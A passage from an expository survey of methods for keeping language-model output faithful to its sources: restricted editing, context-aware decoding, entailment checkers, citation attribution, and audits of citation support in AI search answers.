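Edit tagging gives a system slightly more freedom. *Encode, Tag, Realize* (Malmi, Krause and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, LaserTagger, which was developed at Google. LaserTagger tags each source token KEEP or DELETE. A tag can also carry a phrase to insert before the token, but only from a fixed list, which had 500 entries in most of the experiments. For combining two sentences, LaserTagger also has a SWAP tag, which reverses their order. Simple rules then turn the tags into text.

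In the paper's example, LaserTagger combines "Dylan won Nobel prize" and "Dylan is an American musician" by swapping the two sentences, deleting unneeded words and inserting two commas, which gives "Dylan, an American musician, won Nobel prize." Without the SWAP tag, its output exactly matched the reference for 46.4% of sentence pairs, down from 53.8%. LaserTagger mostly cannot do other kinds of reordering.

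Malmi and colleagues built the list by comparing source texts with their edited versions. They collected the phrases that appeared only in the edited versions and kept the most frequent. A list of 500 phrases was enough to reconstruct 89% of the human summaries in one training set, though the texts were only one or two sentences long. So people seem to need few new words to condense a short text. For splitting long sentences in two, 500 phrases covered only 31% of the examples. The researchers attributed this partly to unrelated changes by the Wikipedia editors who had split the sentences.

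Every word in the output comes from either the source or the list, so a name, date or figure that is in neither cannot appear. But the researchers chose the phrases for their frequency, without regard to how much they could change a meaning. "Because" and "although" were among the most common insertions for combining sentences, as was "n't" for summaries. Replacing "and" with "because" in "The ferry was late and the captain resigned" would add a claim about why the ferry was late.

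| Edit | Output | Entailed by the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything before "the captain" | The captain resigned. | yes |
| Replace "and" with "because" | The ferry was late because the captain resigned. | no |
| Insert "n't" before "late" | The ferry wasn't late and the captain resigned. | no |

The second output states that one event caused the other, but the source reports only that both happened. The captain may have resigned over pay, or because the ferry was late. The third output contradicts the source. Each of these two outputs adds only one entry from the list.

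Deletion can do similar damage without any insertion. In one error that Malmi and colleagues list as affecting both LaserTagger and an unrestricted model, a statement that a postal service "was in no way responsible" became "was responsible". Malmi and Krause (2020), in *Encode, Tag and Realize*, point out that developers can edit the phrase list by hand. Removing "because" and "n't" from the list would prevent the errors in the table, but not the one about the postal service. To prevent that, a system would have to treat negations and qualifications as fixed parts of a sentence, or delete only whole sentences.

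The restrictions did little to reduce the quality of LaserTagger's output. When combining sentences, it did about as well as an unrestricted model based on the same pretrained network, which matched the reference in 53.6% of cases. When trained on only about 4,000 examples of grammar correction, it scored 40.5 out of 100, while the unrestricted model scored 6.9. Invented words and repeated phrases became practically impossible, but the researchers describe hallucinations only as less likely.

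### Favouring the source with context-aware decoding

The methods so far block certain words. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a gentler one, context-aware decoding, which makes words more likely if the source has raised their scores. The program runs the model twice at each step, once with the source and once without it. It then gives every possible next word y an adjusted score:

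adjusted score(y) = (1 + α) × score with source(y) − α × score without source(y)

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary generation. Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for questions where the source contradicts what the model has learned.

Their example is a document stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, the model LLaMA still answered "Two", which had been correct when its training data were collected. Suppose that the two candidate words have the following scores:

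| Word | Score with source | Score without source | Adjusted, α = 0.5 | Adjusted, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Three | 4.6 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

For "Three" with α = 1, the calculation is 2 × 4.6 − 3.0 = 6.2. To get probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If these were the only two words, "Three" would have a probability of 40% in ordinary generation, 60% with α = 0.5 and 77% with α = 1.

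"Two" still has a probability of 23%, because no finite score can bring a probability to zero. The method doesn't block any words, although *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists it under constrained decoding.

A more serious limit is that context-aware decoding has no effect when the source has no bearing on the next word. The scores with and without the source are then the same, and the formula reduces to (1 + α)s − αs = s, as Shi and colleagues note. After "Calais is in", the method therefore leaves "France" and "Belgium" exactly as likely as before. It may even encourage some additions. A report of high winds makes the word "storm" more likely, and the formula would increase that likelihood further.

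Even so, context-aware decoding improved the models of its time. When the largest LLaMA model tested summarised news articles in one sentence, its score on an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 47.7 to 66.4. In one case, ordinary generation included a dead actor's age, which the article did not mention, while context-aware decoding used only information from the article. On questions about documents in which researchers had replaced the true answer with another name, the same model gave the document's answer only 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%.

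Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, repeated the comparison with six newer models of up to 14 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding raised their average score by 7.8 points, to 68.1 out of 100, when the passage contradicted what they had learned. When the passage agreed with it, the method lowered their score by 2.1 points and gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that ordinary generation got right. Doubling the strength, α, increased the loss to 7.7 points, so choosing a large α is not enough to make the method strict.

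Lee and colleagues trace part of the problem to the comparison itself. Removing the source from the prompt also changes the instruction to use it, so the formula mixes two effects. Their method, factorized contrastive decoding, separates these effects by comparing the full prompt with one that has an unrelated passage, and with another that tells the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. Each comparison has its own weight. The method gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, and made 3.7% of right answers wrong, about half as many as context-aware decoding did. It needs three runs of the model for every word.

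One of their tests comes closer to the restriction, because the passage did not contain the answer and the model was instructed to reply "unknown" in that case. Models did so 44.1% of the time with ordinary generation and only 50.0% of the time with the newer method, factorized contrastive decoding.

### Asking and training models to copy

The simplest approach is to tell a model to copy. How well this works now depends heavily on the model and the wording of the request. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines and asked them to support each claim with a verbatim quotation. Practically every quotation from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash was genuine, compared with only 66% from the weakest model, GPT-4.1 mini, even after the researchers allowed for differences in formatting. The models wrote the claims themselves,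 and genuine quotations often didn't fully support the claims beside them.

GPT-5.4 reached 97% in that test. In the study of parent-teacher interviews, 47% of its quotations were verbatim, or 59% if differences in punctuation are ignored, while DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 95%. That study's prompt asked for concerns in the parent's own words, which is less explicit than the request Zhang and colleagues used, and its sources were transcripts of spoken Chinese. Its main comparison also covered only ten interviews. Still, the gap between GPT-5.4's two results suggests that accurate copying on one task is weak evidence that a model will copy accurately on another.

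Long and colleagues tried to make copying a habit. They first measured it with two quantities. If an answer A contains copied fragments f, and |f| is the length of a fragment in tokens, then

copy coverage κ = (1/|A|) Σ |f| and copy density δ = (1/|A|) Σ |f|².

Copy coverage is the share of the answer that is copied text, not the share of the source's content that survives. Density gives extra weight to long copied fragments. In an existing collection of answers from six models, those that copied more also had fewer passages that their sources did not support. But neither quantity measures meaning. The sentence "On Monday high winds never kept the boats in port" reverses the meaning of the ferry report, although nine of its ten words are copied from it, in fragments of four and five words. Its copy coverage is 9/10 = 0.9 and its density is (16 + 25)/10 = 4.1.

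The researchers then compared several prompts. One allowed only source sentences in a new order. Another also allowed short linking phrases, which were not supposed to introduce facts. In a third, one model call wrote an answer and another criticised it, until the answer copied enough and read well. Two automatic checkers scored faithfulness out of 100. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, served as a measure of fluency, with lower values better. DeepSeek-V3 had these averages over three datasets:

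| Prompt | Faithfulness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer with citations | 74.6 | 31.3 |
| Source sentences in a new order | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Source sentences with short links | 80.5 | 32.8 |
| Repeated revision towards copying | 88.9 | 26.1 |

Strict copying gave the most faithful and least fluent answers. Allowing the short links lowered faithfulness by more than ten points, which is consistent with the problems that "because" and "due to" can cause. Two of the other three models showed the same pattern, while the smallest scored slightly higher with links. Repeated revision kept most of the faithfulness and gave the most readable answers, but it doesn't restrict what the model writes along the way.

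A perfect copy should score 100, since its source supports it. The shortfall must come from imperfect copying, checker mistakes, or both. On one dataset, the two checkers gave DeepSeek-V3's reordered sentences average scores of 76 and 93, so checker mistakes probably explain at least some of the shortfall.

Long and colleagues also used such answers to train models, showing them pairs in which the preferred answer copied more. With only 365 training examples, Llama-3.1-8B chose the answer given by a deliberately false passage in 92.6% of cases, compared with 68.1% for the best alternative they tested on that model. This is a large improvement for so little training, but the model still did not follow its source in 7.4% of cases.

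Software can guarantee that quotations are copied from the source by searching for each one and rejecting any it cannot find. The match must be exact to be safe. Zhang and colleagues' check accepted quotations with an ellipsis in the middle, and an ellipsis can replace a "not". With exact matching, a quotation typed by a model is as reliable as one pasted by software. Exact matching cannot check paraphrases, because they use new wording, so a program that allows them has to compare meanings.

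## Free rewriting followed by an entailment check

A developer can let a model write freely instead of limiting it to copied wording, and then test every claim in the result against the source. A program called a checker judges whether the source supports each claim.

Free rewriting keeps the prose fluent, and the entailment check works with any model because it needs only the finished text. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, note that an organisation can correct a model's output this way without changing the model. Checking should also be easier than writing, because a summariser has to decide what matters in a long document and express it well, while a checker only has to answer a yes-or-no question about one claim at a time. A small program might therefore be good enough to check a large model's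 work.

This approach gives up the guarantee that the output is faithful to the source. Most checkers are trained models, and they sometimes approve an output that adds information or changes the meaning.

### From an output to a verdict

Suppose a model summarises the ferry report as "High winds kept the boats in port on Monday and cost the company £40,000." A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. Split the output into claims, here "High winds kept the boats in port on Monday" and "The high winds cost the company £40,000."
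2. Find the source passages that bear on each claim.
3. Score how strongly each passage supports the claim.
4. Combine the scores into a verdict on the whole output.
5. Reject the output, delete the claims that failed, or have a model rewrite them.

Many systems use an entailment model for the third step. It takes a passage and a claim and returns the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The ferry report entails the claim about the winds and is neutral about the £40,000. A checker that rejected only contradictions would miss the invented cost, so it must reject neutral claims too to enforce the restriction.

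Splitting the output into separate claims keeps the supported half of a sentence from making an unsupported half look supported, but it can also cause errors. "It reopened on Tuesday" means little once a program has separated it from the sentence that explains what "it" was. The language model that does the splitting may also correct a false claim before the checker sees it. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* guards against this by prompting the model to copy each claim exactly, even if it seems wrong.

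### Why an average can hide an addition

Early attempts to check summaries with entailment models mostly failed. The models had learned from pairs of single sentences, but researchers gave them a whole document and a whole summary. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, show a three-sentence summary that received a 91% probability of entailment in this way, although nothing in the document supported its last sentence. Their method compares every source sentence with every output sentence instead. With invented scores, the ferry report might produce this table:

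| Source sentence | "The office sold 1,200 tickets on Saturday." | "High winds stopped the boats on Monday." | "The office closed for good on Tuesday." |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dover ferry office sold 1,200 tickets to Calais on Saturday and 900 on Sunday. | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| On Monday high winds kept the boats in port. | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The program keeps the highest score in each column, because one supporting sentence is enough. The simpler version of SummaC then averages these scores, which gives (0.98 + 0.97 + 0.03) / 3 = 0.66. If the pass mark is 0.5, the summary passes despite the invented closure. It would fail if the program used the lowest score, 0.03, instead of the average. The problem is worse in longer summaries. If nineteen sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.03, the average is 0.93.

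Even so, averaging did better than taking the minimum in Laban and colleagues' tests on six collections of summaries that people had labelled. Its balanced accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 68.8% for the minimum and 50% for guessing. One likely reason is that taking the minimum magnifies the checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly fails 5% of faithful sentences, and these errors are independent, it will fail 64% of faithful twenty-sentence summaries (1 − 0.95²⁰).

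The human labels may be another reason. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five open models score each sentence of the summaries in four collections, where people had given only one verdict per summary. On two collections, the average of the sentence scores matched the human verdicts better than the minimum did for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. The researchers then looked at summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. An annotator reviewed 78 such sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Averaging can therefore agree with human labels partly because it misses the same errors.

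A single addition breaks the restriction, so the minimum entailment score is the right rule for enforcing it. The false alarms this rule produces are a reason to improve the checker.

Comparing single sentences causes a different kind of false alarm. Consider the claim "The office sold 900 tickets to Calais the day before high winds kept the boats in port." The ferry report as a whole supports this, but its first sentence doesn't mention the winds and its second doesn't mention tickets. A good entailment model should score the claim low against each sentence, and the minimum would then reject a faithful summary.

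When Laban and colleagues compared claims with blocks of two neighbouring source sentences, accuracy rose by between 0.3 and 0.9 points. One of their entailment models became much less accurate with larger blocks, falling from 70.3% with single source sentences to 57.4% with the full document. Another model, trained on additional data, did slightly better with the full document (73.1%) than with single sentences (72.1%). How finely to divide the source therefore depends on the checker.

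### Decomposed entailment

HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, avoids choosing a single size of passage. A small language model first extracts up to ten claims from the output. Software then divides the source five times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 overlapping passages. An entailment model with 435 million parameters compares each claim with all of them, and the claim's score is

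score = highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction.

The two probabilities may come from different passages. The paper illustrates this with a news story about a city council that approved a transit plan. The mayor supported the plan and a council member voted against it. These are the illustrative scores for a three-sentence summary:

| Claim | Best entailment | Best contradiction | Score |
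|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line. | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion. | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will feature underground parking. | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

HallDetect flags an output if any claim scores zero or less, and this summary has two such claims. A reviewer can see which passage contradicts the claim about the mayor, and that no passage supports the claim about parking. If every score is positive, the program subtracts their geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) from 1 and flags the output if the result is at least 0.5.

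The rule is strict about contradictions but can let additions through. Suppose the best contradiction for the parking claim were 0.01 instead of 0.21, which is plausible because the story doesn't mention parking. The claim would then score 0.05. If the other two claims each scored 0.89, the final figure would be 0.66 and HallDetect would flag the summary. With nine other claims at 0.89, the final figure would be 0.33 and the summary would pass with the underground parking claim still in it. A version meant to enforce the restriction should require every claim to reach a minimum level of entailment.

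The researchers tested HallDetect on news summaries, dialogue summaries, deliberately falsified summaries and answers to biomedical questions. They extracted the claims with each of three language models, so the table gives ranges. For comparison, they ran the same entailment model once on the whole source and the whole output.

| Test | Whole text: flags that were correct | Whole text: unfaithful outputs found | HallDetect: flags that were correct | HallDetect: unfaithful outputs found |
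|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 83% | 52% | 58–64% | 96–100% |
| Dialogue summaries | 21% | 46% | 21–22% | 82–95% |
| Falsified summaries | 57% | 39% | 53–62% | 86–95% |
| Biomedical answers | 36% | 54% | 31–51% | 89–98% |

HallDetect found far more of the unfaithful outputs in every test. It also raised many false alarms, and nearly four in five of the dialogue summaries it flagged were faithful. That may be acceptable if a person reviews each flag, but a pipeline that deleted everything flagged would discard a lot of good text. The experiment both split the output and divided the source, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

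The study also used the same three language models as judges, asking them to reason step by step about the whole output. On news summaries, HallDetect scored between 0.73 and 0.77 on F1, a measure that combines the two percentages in the table, while the judges scored as low as 0.32. The models were small ones from 2024, compressed to run on a home computer's graphics card, so the result is weak evidence about larger judges. The researchers also did not compare HallDetect with SummaC or with small models trained as checkers.

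### Questions, judges and trained checkers

Some checkers compare answers instead of scoring entailment. They generate questions, answer each one from the source and again from the output, and look for differences. If an output states that a storm closed the port on Monday, one generated question might be "What closed the port on Monday?" The output's answer is a storm, but the ferry report mentions no closure. Questions written from the output can reveal additions, while questions written from the source reveal omissions. The method misses any addition that no question covers. It was also slow in Laban and colleagues' tests, where such systems processed 20 to 40 documents a minute and SummaC about 430.

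A simpler design asks a general language model whether the source supports the claim. The model can combine distant passages without special components. It can also give a graded answer, either as a rating on a scale or as a yes or no weighted by the probability it assigned to that word. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) tested both with an 8-billion-parameter model. For short answers to questions, the model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.815. This test was easy because the model compared each answer with a known correct one and did not have to search a long source. The paper also cites earlier studies in which language models used this way were too ready to call a text faithful.

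Large judges are expensive to run on every claim, so other researchers train small models for this one task. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, describe one with 8 billion parameters that also explains each verdict. They started with 35,554 public examples, each consisting of a document, a claim and a label. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each example. Three filters then reduced the set to 11,929:

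- The first removed examples in which DeepSeek's verdict disagreed with the label.
- The second kept an explanation only if it made the correct label more probable to the model they were about to train.
- The third kept an example only if seeing it helped that model with at least half of ten varied test cases.

The researchers then trained FaithLens on another 16,714 examples, rewarding each correct verdict. They added a further reward if an untrained 8-billion-parameter model reached the correct verdict when given FaithLens's explanation. A vague explanation would rarely help such a weak model. When they used a much stronger model for this step, the explanations got worse, perhaps because a strong model can answer correctly even when the explanation is bad.

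Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on twelve collections that cover summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, and claims that require several pieces of evidence. These are average scores out of 100, with the cost of checking 1,200 claims:

| Checker | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |
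| FaithLens's base model before training | 56.3 | not reported |

The lead over GPT-5.2, since superseded, is too small to matter. The large models in this table also had no worked examples in their prompts, and adding some raised GPT-4o's score to 82.5. The difference in cost is much harder to dismiss, and it supports the idea that a small model can check a large one's writing. The training method mattered too, since the same base model reached only 79.1 when the researchers trained it directly on all the original examples.

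In one test, a claim mentioned two American laws, the Lanham Act and the FTC Act. FaithLens's explanation listed other laws mentioned in the document and stated that the Lanham Act was not among them, which a reviewer can confirm by quickly searching the document. Human judges compared 120 explanations and found FaithLens's more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, though GPT-4o's were slightly easier to read.

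Breaking each claim into two to four smaller facts raised FaithLens's score only from 86.4 to 86.6 and multiplied the computation accordingly. The test collections mostly supply single claims or sentences already, so this result does not show that a checker can judge a whole page at once.

### Correcting what fails

Deleting a claim that fails the check is simplest, but the next sentence may then refer to something that is no longer there. Rewriting the claim avoids this, but the new text must also be checked.

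In Xie and Ni's system, one model extracts the claims from a news summary, and two models from other companies judge them. The first model then rewrites only the flagged claims, changing as little as possible. Using different models reduces the risk that a checker repeats the writer's mistake. Keeping the edits small also protects the report's emphasis, which heavy rewriting can change even if every fact has support.

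Their judges, however, see evidence from Wikipedia and the open web as well as the source article. "Calais is in France" would probably pass, so the system tests whether a claim is true more than whether the article supports it. The same applies in part to MedRAGChecker (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), which checks medical answers using both entailment from retrieved documents and a database of biomedical facts. Either system would have to ignore the outside evidence to enforce the restriction.

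The benefit of a check is also hard to measure. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), a system that summarises several documents together scored 0.86 for faithfulness without its entailment check and 0.91 with it. The models that measured faithfulness were similar to the one that did the checking, so some of the gain could come from selecting sentences that such models tend to approve, as the paper acknowledges.

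### Clinical trial summaries for three audiences

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, applied an entailment check to summaries of clinical trials, where added information could do harm. He selected 200 completed trials with published results: 146 on cancer, 34 on mental health and 20 on type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote three summaries of each trial: one for healthcare providers, one for patients, and one for insurers and other bodies that pay for treatment. This gave 1,800 summaries in total.

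The prompts required 150 to 200 words based only on the trial record, banned outside information and instructed the model to acknowledge missing data. A small entailment model then compared each sentence of the output with the record and counted it as supported if the probability of entailment was above 0.5. Williams used the scores to measure faithfulness and did not delete or rewrite the sentences that failed.

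Williams also scored 51 of the summaries by hand on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The summaries scored lowest on unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, and next lowest on factual accuracy, at 2.29. The results were similar for all three audiences, though summaries for patients did slightly worse on unsupported claims. He attributes this to the extra paraphrasing and inference that plain language requires.

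To improve the summaries, Williams added ten related abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, to each prompt. The models were to treat them as background and still take all their information from the trial record. He generated another 1,800 summaries and scored them against the trial record alone:

| Model | Average entailment at first | Change in entailment | Change in contradiction |
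|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.160 | +0.0079 | −0.0100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.165 | +0.0147 | −0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.251 | +0.0141 | −0.0029 |

The share of sentences counted as supported rose by 1.3 percentage points. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a gain this small is statistically significant, but few readers would notice it.

The bigger problem is in the first column of figures, where GPT-4o's average entailment is 0.160. At most 32% of its sentences can score above 0.5, because a larger share would push the average higher. A pipeline that deleted every sentence at or below 0.5 would remove at least two-thirds of them. Given the hand scores, some would deserve deletion, but the checker probably failed many faithful sentences too. For example, an entailment model may well treat a statement that the record gives no data on side effects as neutral, even though the prompt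 asked for such statements.

The hand scores give little reason to trust the checker. Average entailment correlated modestly with the overall human score (0.304), but hardly at all with the score for unsupported claims (−0.058). Williams explains that a plausible addition can receive a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. But a sound entailment model should classify such a claim as neutral and give it a low entailment score. The fault may lie in this set-up, which compared each sentence with the entire trial record, much as the early attempts before SummaC compared summaries with entire documents. A single person also did all the scoring, and with only 51 summaries, the true correlation for unsupported claims could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.33 and +0.22.

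Williams did not score any of the second set of summaries by hand, and the checker could not detect unsupported claims reliably. The experiment therefore does not show whether the added abstracts reduced unsupported claims or gave the models more outside material to include.

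## Tracing each statement back to a source

Attribution links each statement in an output to the passage said to support it, so readers can judge the support themselves instead of trusting a second program to check the first. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that AI agents that write research reports should do this for every key claim, because readers cannot tell from fluent prose or a log of the agent's actions whether the evidence supports what the report states.

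Attribution doesn't limit what a model may write. It enforces the restriction only if someone follows the links and removes the statements that fail.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google set out the usual standard, "attributable to identified sources", in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A statement s passes for a set of passages P if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". A reader would agree that, according to the ferry report, the office sold 2,100 tickets over Saturday and Sunday, so the total passes. The statement that Calais is in France fails because the report doesn't support it.

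The test applies only to complete statements. In the paper's main example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The reader has to expand this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released" before looking for support. The source passage gives his date of birth and the month of the album's release but not his age. The reply still passes because the reader can work out his age from these dates.

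Rashkin and colleagues had annotators apply the standard in two stages. They first read the output without the source and decided whether they could understand it, since a reader who has seen the source may fill in gaps without noticing. They then read the source and rejected the output if the source didn't support every part of it. The standard is stricter than entailment in that annotators also had to reject outputs that were misleadingly worded or left out important context.

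The paper is less exact about background knowledge. In one of its hard cases, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and an output gives the length of the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, so two careful annotators could disagree about whether the source supports the total.

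### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) uses this test to define two measures for answers with citations. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statement. Every statement about the world counts towards recall, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic".

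Suppose an assistant has three pages. Page A is the ferry report. Page B is a harbour log that records a sailing to Calais on Tuesday morning, and page C is a weather report that puts Monday's strongest gust at 60 mph. The assistant writes four sentences:

| Sentence | Pages cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office sold 2,100 tickets to Calais over Saturday and Sunday. | A, B | yes, by A | 1 of 2 |
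| On Monday high winds kept the boats in port, with gusts of up to 60 mph. | A, C | yes, by A and C together | 2 of 2 |
| The boats sailed again on Tuesday after engineers inspected the berths. | B | no, B mentions no inspection | 0 of 1 |
| Calais is in France. | none | no | none |

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 2/4 = 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 3/5 = 60%. A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts if the sentence's citations together support all of it but none does alone. Pages A and C therefore count for the second sentence, but page B doesn't count for the third.

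It is easy to inflate either recall or precision alone. An assistant that cited every page after every sentence would have high recall but low precision. One that gave a single good citation in a long answer would have perfect precision, no matter how much information the rest of the answer added.

Recall can be low even when the output adds no information. If the assistant had cited only page B for the ticket total, recall would fall to 25% because of the faulty citation, although the total would still add nothing to the ferry report.

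### Support and actual use

A link can show that a passage exists, that it supports the statement, or that the model used it to write the statement. Existence is the easiest to establish, because software can open the address or search for the quotation. Systems that paste quotations by reference guarantee that the passage exists. A person or an entailment checker must judge whether the passage supports the statement. It is hardest to establish whether the model used the passage, because the finished text doesn't show it.

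*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why an answer is hard to trace to its source. A model answers "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have known the answer from training and then found a document that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The answer and the citation look the same in both cases. Some systems always post-rationalize, because they write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards.

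The restriction requires only that the source support each statement, wherever the model got it. But a model that answers from memory and then looks for a citation will be right only when its memory agrees with the source. If the document is newer than the model's training data, the model may cite it for an outdated answer. Knowing whether a model uses its sources therefore helps predict how it will behave on documents nobody has checked.

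### Removing passages to see what changes

If a passage led a model to write a statement, the statement should become less likely when the passage is gone. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this idea into a method with four steps:

1. Split the source into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them and calculate how probable the model's original statement is, given what remains.
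3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences that were left in.

For a source of d sentences, the fitted model is

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed in and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. These invented probabilities show how the method would treat two pieces of text based on the ferry report:

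| Sentences left in the source | "The boats stayed in port on Monday" | "France", after "Calais is in" |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets and winds | 90% | 97% |
| Winds only | 88% | 97% |
| Tickets only | 2% | 97% |
| Neither | 2% | 97% |

The statement about the boats has weights of about 6.0 for the sentence on winds and 0.1 for the sentence on tickets. The word "France" has a weight of zero for both, so it must have come from the model's training.

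A long source has too many possible selections to try them all, but a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a fitting method that pushes most weights to zero. In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a source of 98 sentences. Random selections also help when two sentences state the same fact, because removing only one of them would change little. In tests on two small models, ContextCite with 32 selections did at least as well as removing sentences one at a time and at least as well as three other methods.

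A high score shows that a sentence influenced what the model wrote, not that it supports it. If a model misreads a sentence, ContextCite should point to that sentence, although the sentence doesn't support what the model wrote. For the full statement "Calais is in France", the sentence on tickets would probably get a high score because the model would have little reason to mention Calais without it, even though that sentence doesn't give Calais's location.

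The scores can still make checking easier. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B whether its own answers to 2,000 questions were correct. Its judgments were more accurate when it was given only the highest-scoring sentences than when it was given the whole source. But computing the scores requires dozens of extra calculations and access to the model's probabilities.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model uses the passages it cites by adding text instead of removing it. They asked Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, to answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then appended short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor Penguin", to other passages without any context, and asked again. Adding the phrase doesn't make a passage support the answer, so a citation to that passage suggests the model was matching words.

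| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. But the figures are the shares of planted passages that the model cited, so they don't show how many ordinary citations are post-rationalized. The relevant passages were also about the right subject, and some may have given the added phrase a plausible meaning. The test used a compressed version of one 2024 model.

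More recent chatbots also draw on more than they cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traced the claims in their answers and found that most of the supported claims were supported by a cited page. A substantial share were supported only by pages that the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. Other claims had no support in any retrieved page, and these were less often factual. A better link would fix the claims that came from uncited pages, but the unsupported claims add information to what the chatbot had retrieved.

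### Audits of citation support

Liu and colleagues carried out the first large audit of commercial systems in early 2023. They sent 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that generate answers, and 34 trained annotators judged the results. Citation precision averaged 74.5%, and citation recall averaged 51.5%, ranging from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. The engines with the most precise citations also got the lowest ratings for usefulness, though four systems are too few to establish a general rule. Bing Chat, the most precise, often stayed close to the wording of its sources even when the sources were irrelevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

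Most recent audits concern Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. The audits' figures differ widely. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026 by searching for trending queries. A language model split them into 98,020 claims, compared each claim with the pages its overview cited, and classed 11.0% as unsupported. The pages did not address 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. One overview described the crewed Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but its sources described a flight around the Moon that did not enter orbit.

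The 11.0% figure is probably too low by the standard of entailment. Xu and colleagues accepted another 4.4% of claims as "vague", meaning that the sources supported them only in broader terms. One such claim was that the 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., a time the sources gave for the previous year's ceremony. Counting every vague claim as an addition would raise the figure to 15.4%. But Xu and colleagues also left out cited social media pages, which may have supported some of the claims that failed.

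Health questions gave much worse results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 of them to Google in September 2026. A checker called HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could score. It had been stricter than human coders on a sample of 100 statements, so the researchers corrected for its errors and estimated the true figure at 56.7% (range 45% to 69%). A further 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake that was on none of the cited pages.

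Part of the gap between these two audits comes from the questions, since trending searches are mostly about sport and entertainment and are simpler than the health questions. The audits also used different checkers and different tests. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues looked for it in the pages cited for the particular statement. A claim with a misplaced link could therefore pass Xu and colleagues' test but fail Agnoli and colleagues'.

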